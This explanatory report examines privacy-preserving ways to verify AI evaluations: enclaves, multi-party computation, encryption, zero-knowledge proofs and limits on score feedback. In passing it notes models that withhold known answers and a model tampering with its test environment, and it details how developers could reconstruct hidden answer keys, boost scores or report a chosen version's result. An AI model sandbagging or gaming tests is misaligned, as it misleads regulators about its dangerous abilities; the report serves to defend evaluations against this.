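The enclave ran on Google's cloud, with Intel's memory encryption and a single H100 GPU. Google sent in the model's weights, and AVERI sent in encrypted prompts. AVERI later decrypted and graded the model's replies. According to OpenMined, AVERI could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. Google would therefore depend on AVERI to tell it what had gone wrong.

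The technical report on the pilot, by Trask and colleagues, explains the design at length but contains no results. It does not give a score, the number of prompts or the time the tests took. It states that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work, but its source is a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not a measurement from the pilot. It also does not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were those of the model on sale. The main evidence that the pilot worked is the participants' joint statement, which deserves some weight because AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute risked exposing their unreleased prompts.

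The paper identifies legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, as in 2024. The code review was also incomplete, since Google could not rebuild the whole model from open-source functions and AVERI agreed to go ahead without checking all the code. Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the enclave they describe measures software as it loads, so it would catch later tampering only if something kept measuring the software during the test.

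### Whether the pilot was double-blind

Google's announcement calls the pilot the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. All three parts of that description can be disputed.

By "double-blind", the partners mean that neither side could see the other's material. In a medical trial, the term means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the treatment, so their expectations cannot affect the outcome. In this test, AVERI knew which model it was testing, and its own staff graded the replies. A grader who expected Gemini to behave well might have marked it generously, and nothing in the enclave would have prevented that. OpenMined sometimes puts the term in quotation marks, and "mutual privacy", the phrase Bucknall and colleagues use, describes the arrangement better. Even this privacy depended partly on Google, which supplied the model,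 the cloud and the service that verified the attestation.

The pilot's claim to be first holds only for its combination of a large AI company's closed language model with another organisation's closed test. The 2024 trial had used the same approach with public material. Three weeks before Google's announcement, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a platform for medical AI had begun using enclaves to test models on patient data without exposing the data or the models' code.

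The label "frontier class" is also generous, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a light model that fitted on one GPU. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models, with trillions of parameters, to need clusters of protected machines joined by encrypted connections, and they leave that to future work.

### What enclaves cost in speed

Other measurements make the 5% figure plausible for ordinary tests on a single GPU. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an overhead below 7% for typical use of language models on the H100's generation of chips, and almost none for large models or long texts. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed inside an enclave, and most of the delay comes from encrypting the data that it and the main processor send each other. A large model spends more of its time calculating, so the delay is a smaller share of the total.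 Hazy Research likewise reports less than 1% added delay with a large model and long prompts.

Results for newer chips are similar. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one machine with NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with the protections on and off, and found that the protections reduced output by a few per cent if the operator had configured the system correctly. NVIDIA also claims minimal overhead for this generation. *OpenPcc* measures only the overhead of its own software for checking attestations and keeping records, which added less than 10% to the GPU's working time on each request, on top of any slowdown from the protected hardware.

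There is less evidence for models that need several GPUs. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, looked for public measurements in June and found that nearly all covered only a single H100-generation GPU. But for a test of 1,000 short questions, a difference of a few per cent would hardly matter, and the staff time spent on approvals would cost more.

### Access to the inside of a model

The pilots gave evaluators only the model's replies. A model that answers 300 of the 1,000 chemistry questions correctly may contain little knowledge of chemistry, or it may have learned to withhold correct answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, argues that tests of replies cannot reliably detect suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer has only partly removed. Evaluators would need to study the model's internal calculations, but developers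 refuse to reveal these for fear of exposing trade secrets.

The proposal would put the model in an enclave with a standard interface that gives the evaluator selected information about the model's calculations but never the weights. A second control would limit how much of that information could leave the enclave. This control matters more than in an ordinary test, because detailed records of a model's calculations reveal much more about its design than a score does. The proposal describes three ways of dividing trust among the parties, so that more developers might find one acceptable. The enclave technology is ready for use, according to the proposal, but nobody has yet built and tested the interface.

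Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried something similar on a small scale. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to a reply. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs, and its own technical brief reports an overhead of 33–38%. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, whose commercial platform hosted the experiment, also reports the result. Its breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and does not attribute the 38.3% at the top of the range to that model.

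The way the tool works makes the overhead much higher than in an ordinary test. A GPU normally needs hundreds of separate instructions from the main processor to produce one token. To save time, the serving software records the whole sequence once, then replays it with a single instruction. The tool cannot copy out activations during a replay, so it turns replay off, and the processor has to send every instruction separately. In an enclave, the processor and GPU also have to encrypt the traffic between them.

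McCann-Sayles and Verma separated these effects by timing the same software with and without an enclave.

| Software | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (6.7% for GLM-5.1) |
| Ordinary, without replay | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| With vllm-lens, which turns replay off | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (33.4% for GLM-5.1) |

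Turning off replay accounts for most of the difference, and copying the activations for very little. The percentages don't include a larger slowdown from using vllm-lens at all. Even without an enclave, using it took about 3.5 times as long as running the model normally, and with the enclave it took nearly 5 times as long. An evaluator that wants to study activations therefore faces most of the slowdown whether or not it uses an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off replay only for the layers under study, but have not yet tried it.

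## Proving a result by cryptography alone

An enclave protects its contents only if the chip maker designed the hardware well and guards its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, lists this dependence among the drawbacks of confidential computing, along with weak protection against skilled attackers who have physical access to the machine. Some researchers would rather rely on mathematics, because outsiders can study a published cryptographic method but can't inspect the inside of a chip. Breaking such a method would usually mean defeating ciphers or hash functions that experts have attacked for years. Solberg (2026) adds in *Sable* that anyone can check a cryptographic proof of a model's output at any later time without having the weights.

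Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption keep the questions and the weights secret while the test runs. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets people who were not there verify that the result is correct.

### Multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, each party splits its private numbers into random-looking shares and distributes them among the parties. The parties calculate with the shares and reassemble only the final result. Suppose three test owners have found 12, 30 and 7 faulty questions, and want to know the total without any of them revealing its own count. They keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 212 becomes 12.

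| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A splits 12 | 81 | 45 | 86 | 212, or 12 |
| Owner B splits 30 | 17 | 64 | 49 | 130, or 30 |
| Owner C splits 7 | 92 | 33 | 82 | 207, or 7 |
| Each owner adds its column | 90 | 42 | 17 | 149, or 49 |

Each owner picks two shares at random and chooses the third so that the row adds up to its count. Each owner then adds the shares in its own column and announces the sum. The announced sums give the right total, 49. Owner B received 45 from owner A, but 45 is equally likely whatever A's count is. B can work out only that the other two counts add up to 19.

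A language model also has to multiply its weights by numbers derived from the question, and multiplying shares is harder. If two parties hold shares of x and y, the product contains terms that mix one party's share with the other's, and neither can compute those alone. One standard solution gives them, in advance, shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab. They reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and use the identity

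xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

Both parties now know the two differences, so each can compute its share of xy from its shares of a, b and ab. A large model needs billions of multiplications for each token, and other steps, such as finding the largest of several numbers, need more complicated protocols. The two computers therefore exchange messages throughout the test.

### Enclaves and multi-party computation compared

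*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares this method directly with enclaves. Its open-source platform offers five ways to test a model on private questions, and the choice depends on whom the parties trust. The owner can send its questions to the API of a developer it trusts, or run an open model on its own computer if others trust it to report the result correctly. The two sides can also use a trusted host or an enclave. If they trust neither each other nor a host, they can use EzPC, Microsoft's software for multi-party computation.

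The team measured the last three options on cloud machines with H100 GPUs. EzPC used two machines, one for each side, joined by a 24-gigabit-per-second connection. The figures below are for one test item.

| Model and test | Trusted host | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Data exchanged in multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 (text) | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
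| Airavata on IndicXNLI (text) | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.2 s | 15 GB |
| Llama 2 7B on LAMBADA (text) | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.3 s | 39 GB |
| VGG16 on ImageNet (images) | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 GB |

For Llama 2 7B, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, while multi-party computation took about 230 times as long as the enclave. For Airavata, it took about 1,400 times as long. At the Llama 2 rates, the 1,000 hazardous chemistry questions would take under a minute in an enclave, but multi-party computation would take 3.4 hours and require the two sides to exchange 39 terabytes. Rajore and colleagues call the overhead of multi-party computation "tractable", which is fair for an occasional test of a small model over a fast connection.

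Multi-party computation also has weaknesses that faster computers would not fix. Both sides must know the model's architecture, which an enclave can hide. The most efficient versions, including EzPC, assume that both sides follow the agreed protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. Rajore and colleagues point to stricter protocols that drop this assumption, but *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer system for two servers, still relies on it and reveals the model's architecture.

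Even the strictest protocol uses whatever numbers the parties enter. The developer could enter the weights of a weaker model, and the owner would receive a correctly calculated score for the wrong model. A regulator who took no part would have to trust the two sides' report of the score.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read. The owner would encrypt its questions with a key only it holds and send them to the developer. The developer would run its model on the encrypted questions and return encrypted answers, which the owner would decrypt and mark. The weights would stay on the developer's servers.

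A toy scheme shows how this is possible. Suppose the owner's secret key is 101. To encrypt a 1, the owner adds it to a random multiple of 101 and a small even number, known as noise. The result might be 707 + 6 + 1 = 714 one time and 404 + 4 + 1 = 409 another. To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

The developer does not know the key but can still multiply the encrypted numbers, which gives 292,026. The owner finds a remainder of 35, which is odd, and correctly reads a 1. If the developer multiplies by 409 once more, the remainder is 74 and the owner reads a 0, which is wrong because the noise has grown larger than the key. Practical schemes use much larger numbers and shrink the noise from time to time, which is slow.

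Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation add significant overhead to ordinary computing, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). Research on homomorphic encryption for language models continues with work such as *ROSETTA* (2026), which combines two schemes, CKKS and TFHE, to generate text. But encryption alone does not show which model the developer used, because encrypted answers from a model that needed less computing would decrypt just as well.

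### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights. After the test, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gave the stated answers. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C:

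A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

The semicolons separate the rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 1, and multiplies B by them to get 21 and 29. Multiplying A by 21 and 29 gives 79 and 179. Multiplying C by 3 and 1 gives the same result, so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last figure would have been 180 and the claim would have failed. For tables with thousands of rows, this check takes thousands of times less work than the full multiplication, and a false table is very unlikely to pass if the checker draws from a large enough range of numbers.

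To prove a whole model's calculation, the developer applies random checks of this kind to every step. It commits to the intermediate numbers as well as the weights, and takes the random numbers for the checks from a hash of those commitments, so it cannot choose false values to suit the checks. Using the hash also lets the developer make the proof alone, and anyone can verify it later. To keep the weights secret, the developer uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals.

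### From single answers to a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the two sides. The paper's software converts a model into a list of equations and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the test as usual, then makes a separate proof for each answer. Each proof includes the hash of the weights, so a reader can confirm that the same model gave every answer.

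The developer can combine the proofs in three ways. It can bundle them in one file, which takes little computation and lets readers calculate their own scores, including ones the developer would rather not publish. But this reveals all the answers, which a competitor could use to train a copycat model. It can add a further proof that all the others are valid, which takes more computation and still reveals the answers. Or it can write a special proof that includes the marking and reveals only the score. This keeps the answers private, but somebody has to audit the marking code, and each type of test needs its own version.

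The models were tiny. An image model with about 20,000 parameters took 3 seconds per proof. NanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte proving key. Checking the proof took less than 3 seconds. At NanoGPT's rate, proving 1,000 one-letter answers in sequence would take 32 days, even though the model is far too small to answer chemistry questions.

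In this design the weights are secret but the questions are public. South and colleagues say that hiding the questions too is "immediately possible", but warn that the results would be "information-free in a vacuum". A proof that a hidden model answered 870 of 1,000 hidden questions correctly could be valid even if every question were as easy as two plus two. To give such a score meaning, South and colleagues suggest that a developer could compare two models on the same committed test, a regulator could run a private test that people already respect, or the owner could prove separate facts about the questions.

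### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs have since become much faster. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Solberg's system, Sable, followed the same month. The table compares both with nanoGPT and the 2024 system zkLLM, using figures from South and colleagues and from Solberg. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

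| System | Model | Amount of text | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 1 generated token | 2,781 s | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |

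FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single GPU, so a proof is now practical for a model with 400 billion parameters if it is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its parameters (here about 17 billion) for each token. Sable's largest models that use every parameter for every token have about 32 billion. The makers of both systems reported these figures themselves, but they have published their code, so others can repeat the measurements. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for another model and has not released its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

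Earlier attempts on large models were far slower than FlashProve. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Infobae. In May, the AViD report called real-time proofs for frontier models "increasingly plausible" in the coming years. FlashProve is not yet real-time, since a batch of 24 prompts takes nearly four minutes.

Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use. Solberg's proofs of Qwen2.5 took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model in his own software, and he estimates that one 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. A regulator could afford this for a single test, though a company could hardly afford it for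 every reply to a customer.

The limits on what these systems can prove matter more for testing. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which rules out long agent tasks. By default, each proof covers only one generated token. Proofs hide the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that proving time might leak information about the weights. After about 16 million requests, the provider has to repeat the 39-minute step that commits to the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design without this limit, in which each proof uses fresh masks for every value that depends on the weights.

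Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens and can prove that the developer followed the rules for random sampling, which FlashProve cannot do. But it has no masking, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. He therefore recommends Sable for auditors of open models.

Both systems also prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can slightly change the result. A proof needs one exact answer, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 predicted the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard text. Sable's two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a stricter comparison, in which none of 192 replies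 from the ordinary model matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest company that served the ordinary model would therefore fail a check that required an exact match.

Checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals only those along selected paths through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of Llama 2 7B. However, the server also has to reveal the weights along each path, and the check would miss errors elsewhere.

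### Checking the score of 870

The chemistry test suits FlashProve unusually well because its questions are short and each answer is a single letter. The developer commits to the model's weights, and the test's owner commits to the questions and answer key. If the model is similar to Llama 4 Maverick, one GPU could prove all 1,000 answers in about 2.6 hours at FlashProve's published speed. The proofs would take up 19 gigabytes, and checking each one would take 21 seconds on one processor thread.

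The regulator would need the questions and answers to check the proofs. It could open the owner's commitment, verify that the committed model gave each answer, mark the answers against the key and confirm the total of 870. These checks would reveal any miscount, invented transcript or swapped question. If the owner would not show the regulator the whole test, the developer could instead make one proof of the total, as South and colleagues describe. The regulator would then want to read a random sample of the committed questions to check that they were about hazardous chemistry.

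This method protects the owner much less than the developer. Computing the proof requires both the weights and the questions, and in FlashProve's design the developer computes it and so sees the questions. The owner could treat those questions as used up and write new ones for the next test. The two sides could also run the proving software in an enclave. A flaw in the chip might then leak the questions, but it would not let anyone forge the score.

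The regulator would also have to trust the proof software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast proof checker has no formal guarantee either, though it agreed with the slower Lean version on every test proof.

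Customers must also trust that the developer is serving the model that was tested. The 870 result comes from the whole-number version, and customers may be using the ordinary one. South and colleagues suggest that a customer or auditor could pick a reply at random and challenge the developer to prove that the tested model produced it. This would work only if the developer served the whole-number version or the check allowed for small differences.

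Like an attestation, a proof cannot reveal a wrong answer key or show whether the model had seen the questions before. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed proving facts about training, such as how much computing power a developer had used, but that figure would not show whether the 1,000 questions were in the training data.

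## How much the results themselves give away

Enclaves and proofs can hide the 1,000 hazardous chemistry questions, but a developer that receives a test result still learns something about the hidden answers. A few overall scores reveal almost nothing, but hundreds or thousands of scores, or a few lists of which answers were right, can reveal the whole answer key, even if the developer has never read a question.

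### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the key to 1,000 questions holds 2,000. A total score can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, and therefore carries at most

log₂(1,001) ≈ 9.97 bits

Since 2,000 divided by 9.97 is about 200.6, someone who starts with no idea of the answers needs at least 201 exact scores to be sure of the whole key. The table shows the same calculation for other ways of reporting a result.

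| What the developer receives after each test | Most it can carry | Fewest tests that could fix the key |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 2,000 |
| Score rounded to a whole percentage | 6.7 bits | 301 |
| Exact score | 10 bits | 201 |
| Exact scores on 10 topics of 100 questions | 67 bits | 31 |
| Exact scores on 100 groups of 10 questions | 346 bits | 6 |
| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 bits | 3 |

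Simple attacks that use the total score to work out the answers need far more than 201 scores. The developer could submit a program that returns chosen letters instead of a real model's answers. The program first answers A to everything, which reveals how many answers are A. It then changes its answer to question 1 to B. If the total rises by one, the answer is B, and if it falls by one, the answer is A. If the total stays the same, one more score settles whether the answer is C or D. Doing this for the whole test takes about 1,500 scores on average. An enclave would not prevent a similar attack, because the program can tell questions apart by a hash of their text. The developer would not learn the text of the questions, but its program could return the right letter when a question came up again.

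A developer with a good model needs fewer scores to work out the answer key. If it knows its model's 1,000 replies and learns that 870 are correct, only about 2^759 of the 2^2000 possible keys remain. Most of that knowledge was already in the model, and the score confirmed it. The developer would need at least 77 more exact scores to be sure of correcting the other 130 replies.

The limit of 10 bits applies only to a count of right answers. Some tests ask a model for probabilities and score them by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. An attacker can choose the probabilities so that every possible answer key produces a different total. Similarly, if three questions were worth 1, 2 and 4 points, a total of 5 could only mean that the first and third were right. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows that a single log-loss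 score can reveal every answer in a test of any size. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017), Whitehill used a version of the attack on small batches of answers in the first stage of a cancer-screening competition. Whitehill got a perfect score and placed fourth out of 848 without training a model for the task. A test owner can prevent this attack by reporting only the number of right answers.

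### Results for each question, and transcripts

If the results of a four-option multiple-choice test show which questions were answered correctly, a developer can work out the full answer key in three runs. Its program answers A to every question in the first run, B in the second and C in the third, and the answer to any question marked wrong all three times must be D. An honest run reveals nearly as much if the developer has its model's replies. If the model gets 870 questions right, the developer learns those 870 answers and can rule out one option on each of the others.

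Scores on small groups of questions can also show whether individual replies were marked correct, since 5 out of 5 means all five were. Scores on overlapping groups can do the same. If the owner reports 870 out of 1,000, then withdraws one faulty question and reports 869 out of 999, the developer learns that the owner had marked its reply to that question correct.

Transcripts reveal the most test material because they usually contain the questions. Deleting the questions helps only a little, because a model often restates a question as it answers. A reply that explains why two chemicals react dangerously shows what the question was about, and may be more hazardous than the question.

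A verifier has good reason to ask for transcripts, which can reveal grading errors and cheating by agents that a total score would hide. The owner can show them to a reviewer under contract. If a transcript reaches the developer, the owner should treat the test question in it as released.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Repeated testing can mislead a verifier even when nobody has worked out any of the answers. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, and each would get 87% of all possible hazardous chemistry questions right. On any particular 1,000 questions, some versions will score higher than others by chance. If these chance differences are independent, the best version will score about 89% and the worst about 85%. The range is narrower in practice because versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions. A developer that wants its model to look harmless can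 report the worst version's score without ever having read the test, but that version's advantage would disappear on new questions.

The effect grows when a developer builds each version on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a "boosting attack" on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question the way most of the kept sheets did. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. On 1,000 questions, 100 random sheets would raise the expected score to about 57%, and 1,000 sheets would raise it to about 71%. The attacker would still get only half of any new questions right.

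An attacker that receives k scores on a test of n yes-or-no questions can generally inflate its result by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the worst possible inflation is smaller when each question has more options. Rounding the scores helps less than a count of the bits they reveal would suggest, because the attack still works if rounding shifts each score by up to 1/√n. For 1,000 questions, that is about 3 percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages gives little protection.

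### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which teams enter again and again. It handles each entry in three steps.

1. The owner scores the new entry in private and compares it with the best score released so far.
2. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the owner releases it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. If not, the owner repeats the old best score.

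An entrant therefore can't tell a slightly better version from a much worse one, so a boosting attack has little information to combine. With a margin of 3 points, the released score can improve only about 34 times, however many entries there are. By the paper's counting argument, the feedback on 10,000 entries would fit into about 720 bits, while exact scores on a 1,000-question test would take nearly 100,000 bits.

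The Ladder guarantees that the best score on the leaderboard stays close to the true accuracy of the best entry, whatever the entrants do. With k entries and n test examples, its largest error grows in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for a board that releases every score. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 therefore multiplies the Ladder's largest error by about 1.26 and the other board's by 10.

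These expressions leave out constants, which matter for a small test. With 1,000 questions and 100 entries, the paper's full formula guarantees only that the error is below about 33 percentage points, which is no use to a regulator. The Ladder did much better in trials than this guarantee. Under a boosting attack on 4,000 hidden answers, its error stayed within the range expected from chance, while the ordinary board's scores quickly inflated. On 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary board, so it did little harm to honest entrants.

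In those trials, the margin depended on how much the results of two entries differed. If a new version of the chemistry model changed the result on 100 of the 1,000 questions, it would have to gain more than about 10 marks before the owner released its score. If the owner of a test of dangerous knowledge expected the developer to want a low score, it would also have to reverse the Ladder, releasing a new score only when it fell below the lowest so far by more than the margin.

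### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) considers a more general problem, in which a developer wants to check many of its own findings against hidden data, known as a holdout. The developer also has practice questions from the same source. The paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each result on the practice questions with the result on the hidden ones. If the two are close, the developer is told only that they agree; otherwise, it receives the hidden result with random noise added.

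The number of checks the guarantee covers can grow exponentially with the number of hidden questions, but the number of disagreements can grow only with the square of the number of hidden questions. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the limit more simply, saying that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size. Doubling the hidden questions would allow about four times as many uses. The noise makes this possible because it keeps any single question from having much effect on the results the developer sees.

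A second algorithm, SparseValidate, relies on short answers instead of noise. Suppose the owner wants to avoid reporting a score more than 10 points from a model's true accuracy. If the developer chose the model without any feedback, the chance of such an error on 1,000 questions is less than 1 in 200 million. Each bit of feedback can at most double that chance, so after 20 pass-or-fail results it is still below 0.5%. Two exact scores reveal about the same 20 bits and so raise the chance by about as much. After a third exact score, the next one might still be accurate, but the owner could no longer prove that it was likely to be.

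### Repeated testing in practice

These results concern a determined attacker, but ordinary developers seem to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the public rankings of more than 100 competitions with final rankings on data that the organisers used only once, and finds little evidence of substantial distortion. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who act only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule, even if the leaderboard releases every score.

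Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this explanation may fail when a test reports several scores. A model can then be the best at coding, at translation or on some weighted average, so many more entries count as a clear improvement. They attacked archived results from four public language model tests. Each entry was a random rule that sent some prompts to one model and the rest to another. They submitted up to 32,768 rules (2,048 for one test), then combined the promising ones by majority vote.

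Researchers compared two limited kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In 48.5% of trials, the final entry was a false winner, meaning it came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. In the other, the attacker saw a score for each task unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task and better on one. The rate of false winners was then 95.2%. No final entry came first on the fresh questions in any trial. On the HELM Capabilities test, requiring an improvement of half a percentage point cut the rate to 66.8% with task scores and 8.4% with overall scores. Wider margins reduced it further but also hid real improvements.

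The attack shows what topic scores make possible, but few owners would score thousands of entries from one company. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

A developer can benefit from repeated testing even if the test has no fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's rating from the votes.

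*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on records of about 2 million of these contests. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's leaderboard for vision models. It also found 10 private versions from Google and none from academic labs. Developers could test these versions anonymously and keep the weaker ones' ratings private. The researchers could not see the private ratings, so the paper doesn't show how much Meta gained.

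To measure the possible benefit, researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model made by Cohere. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A simulation suggested a bigger effect, but the paper reports its size inconsistently. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions.

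Private versions also give a developer data, because it sees the prompts when it serves its own model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. When they increased the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena, which ran the site, disputed these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the identical copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. It denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer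 could test as many versions as the site had room for.

The overlapping margins do not refute the criticism, because a developer that picks the best of many versions exploits random error. If the margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would receive a rating about 20 points too high. LMArena's point about new votes is stronger, because those votes come from prompts that played no part in the choice. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own site.

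They also disagreed about whether the site had disclosed its rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* had described anonymous tests of unreleased models, but in its reply LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions. LMArena (2025) included that statement in the policy it published in September. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site also began that month to mark ratings from private testing as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the model's release.

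A separate complaint was that the version of Llama 4 on the board differed from the one Meta released. LMArena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers seeking an early public listing to confirm in writing that the model was identical to the one they would release. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps that rule and still lets developers test multiple private versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and limit each company to a few versions, perhaps three at a time.

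### What each protection costs the verifier

An owner can limit how many results a developer receives. Ten exact scores carry at most 100 bits, a twentieth of the chemistry key. The limit has to apply to the whole company, because separate accounts weaken even the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Results that only the regulator sees don't have to count towards the limit. The drawback is that a developer that repairs its model may have no attempts left to show the improvement. The owner should also publish the number of attempts, since a score of 870 on a first attempt is better evidence than the same score as the best of 27 attempts.

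Rounding scores to whole percentages loses almost no information for the regulator, because the 95% interval for a score of 870 out of 1,000 already runs from about 85% to 89%. Reporting only a pass or fail loses much more, because the regulator can't tell a model just below the danger threshold from one far below it. The owner could send the developer the pass or fail result and give the regulator the score.

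Random noise is harder to use well, because a developer can submit the same model repeatedly and average the results. If the noise typically shifts a score by 2 points, averaging 100 results would reduce the error to about 0.2 points. The owner therefore also has to limit the number of results or always return the same noisy score for the same model. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) shows that attackers can recover hidden answers even from noisy values of several common fine-grained measures, including some related to log loss. Noise also makes a score harder to verify, because a regulator who reruns the test will get a different number. The owner could commit to the noise beforehand and reveal it to an auditor later.

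The owner can set a minimum number of questions for each topic score. A minimum of 50 would allow up to 20 topics in the chemistry test, provided the groups of questions never overlapped or changed. But a model might be dangerously good at a topic with only 12 questions. Its score there would be merged into a larger group's, so the regulator would need that score separately.

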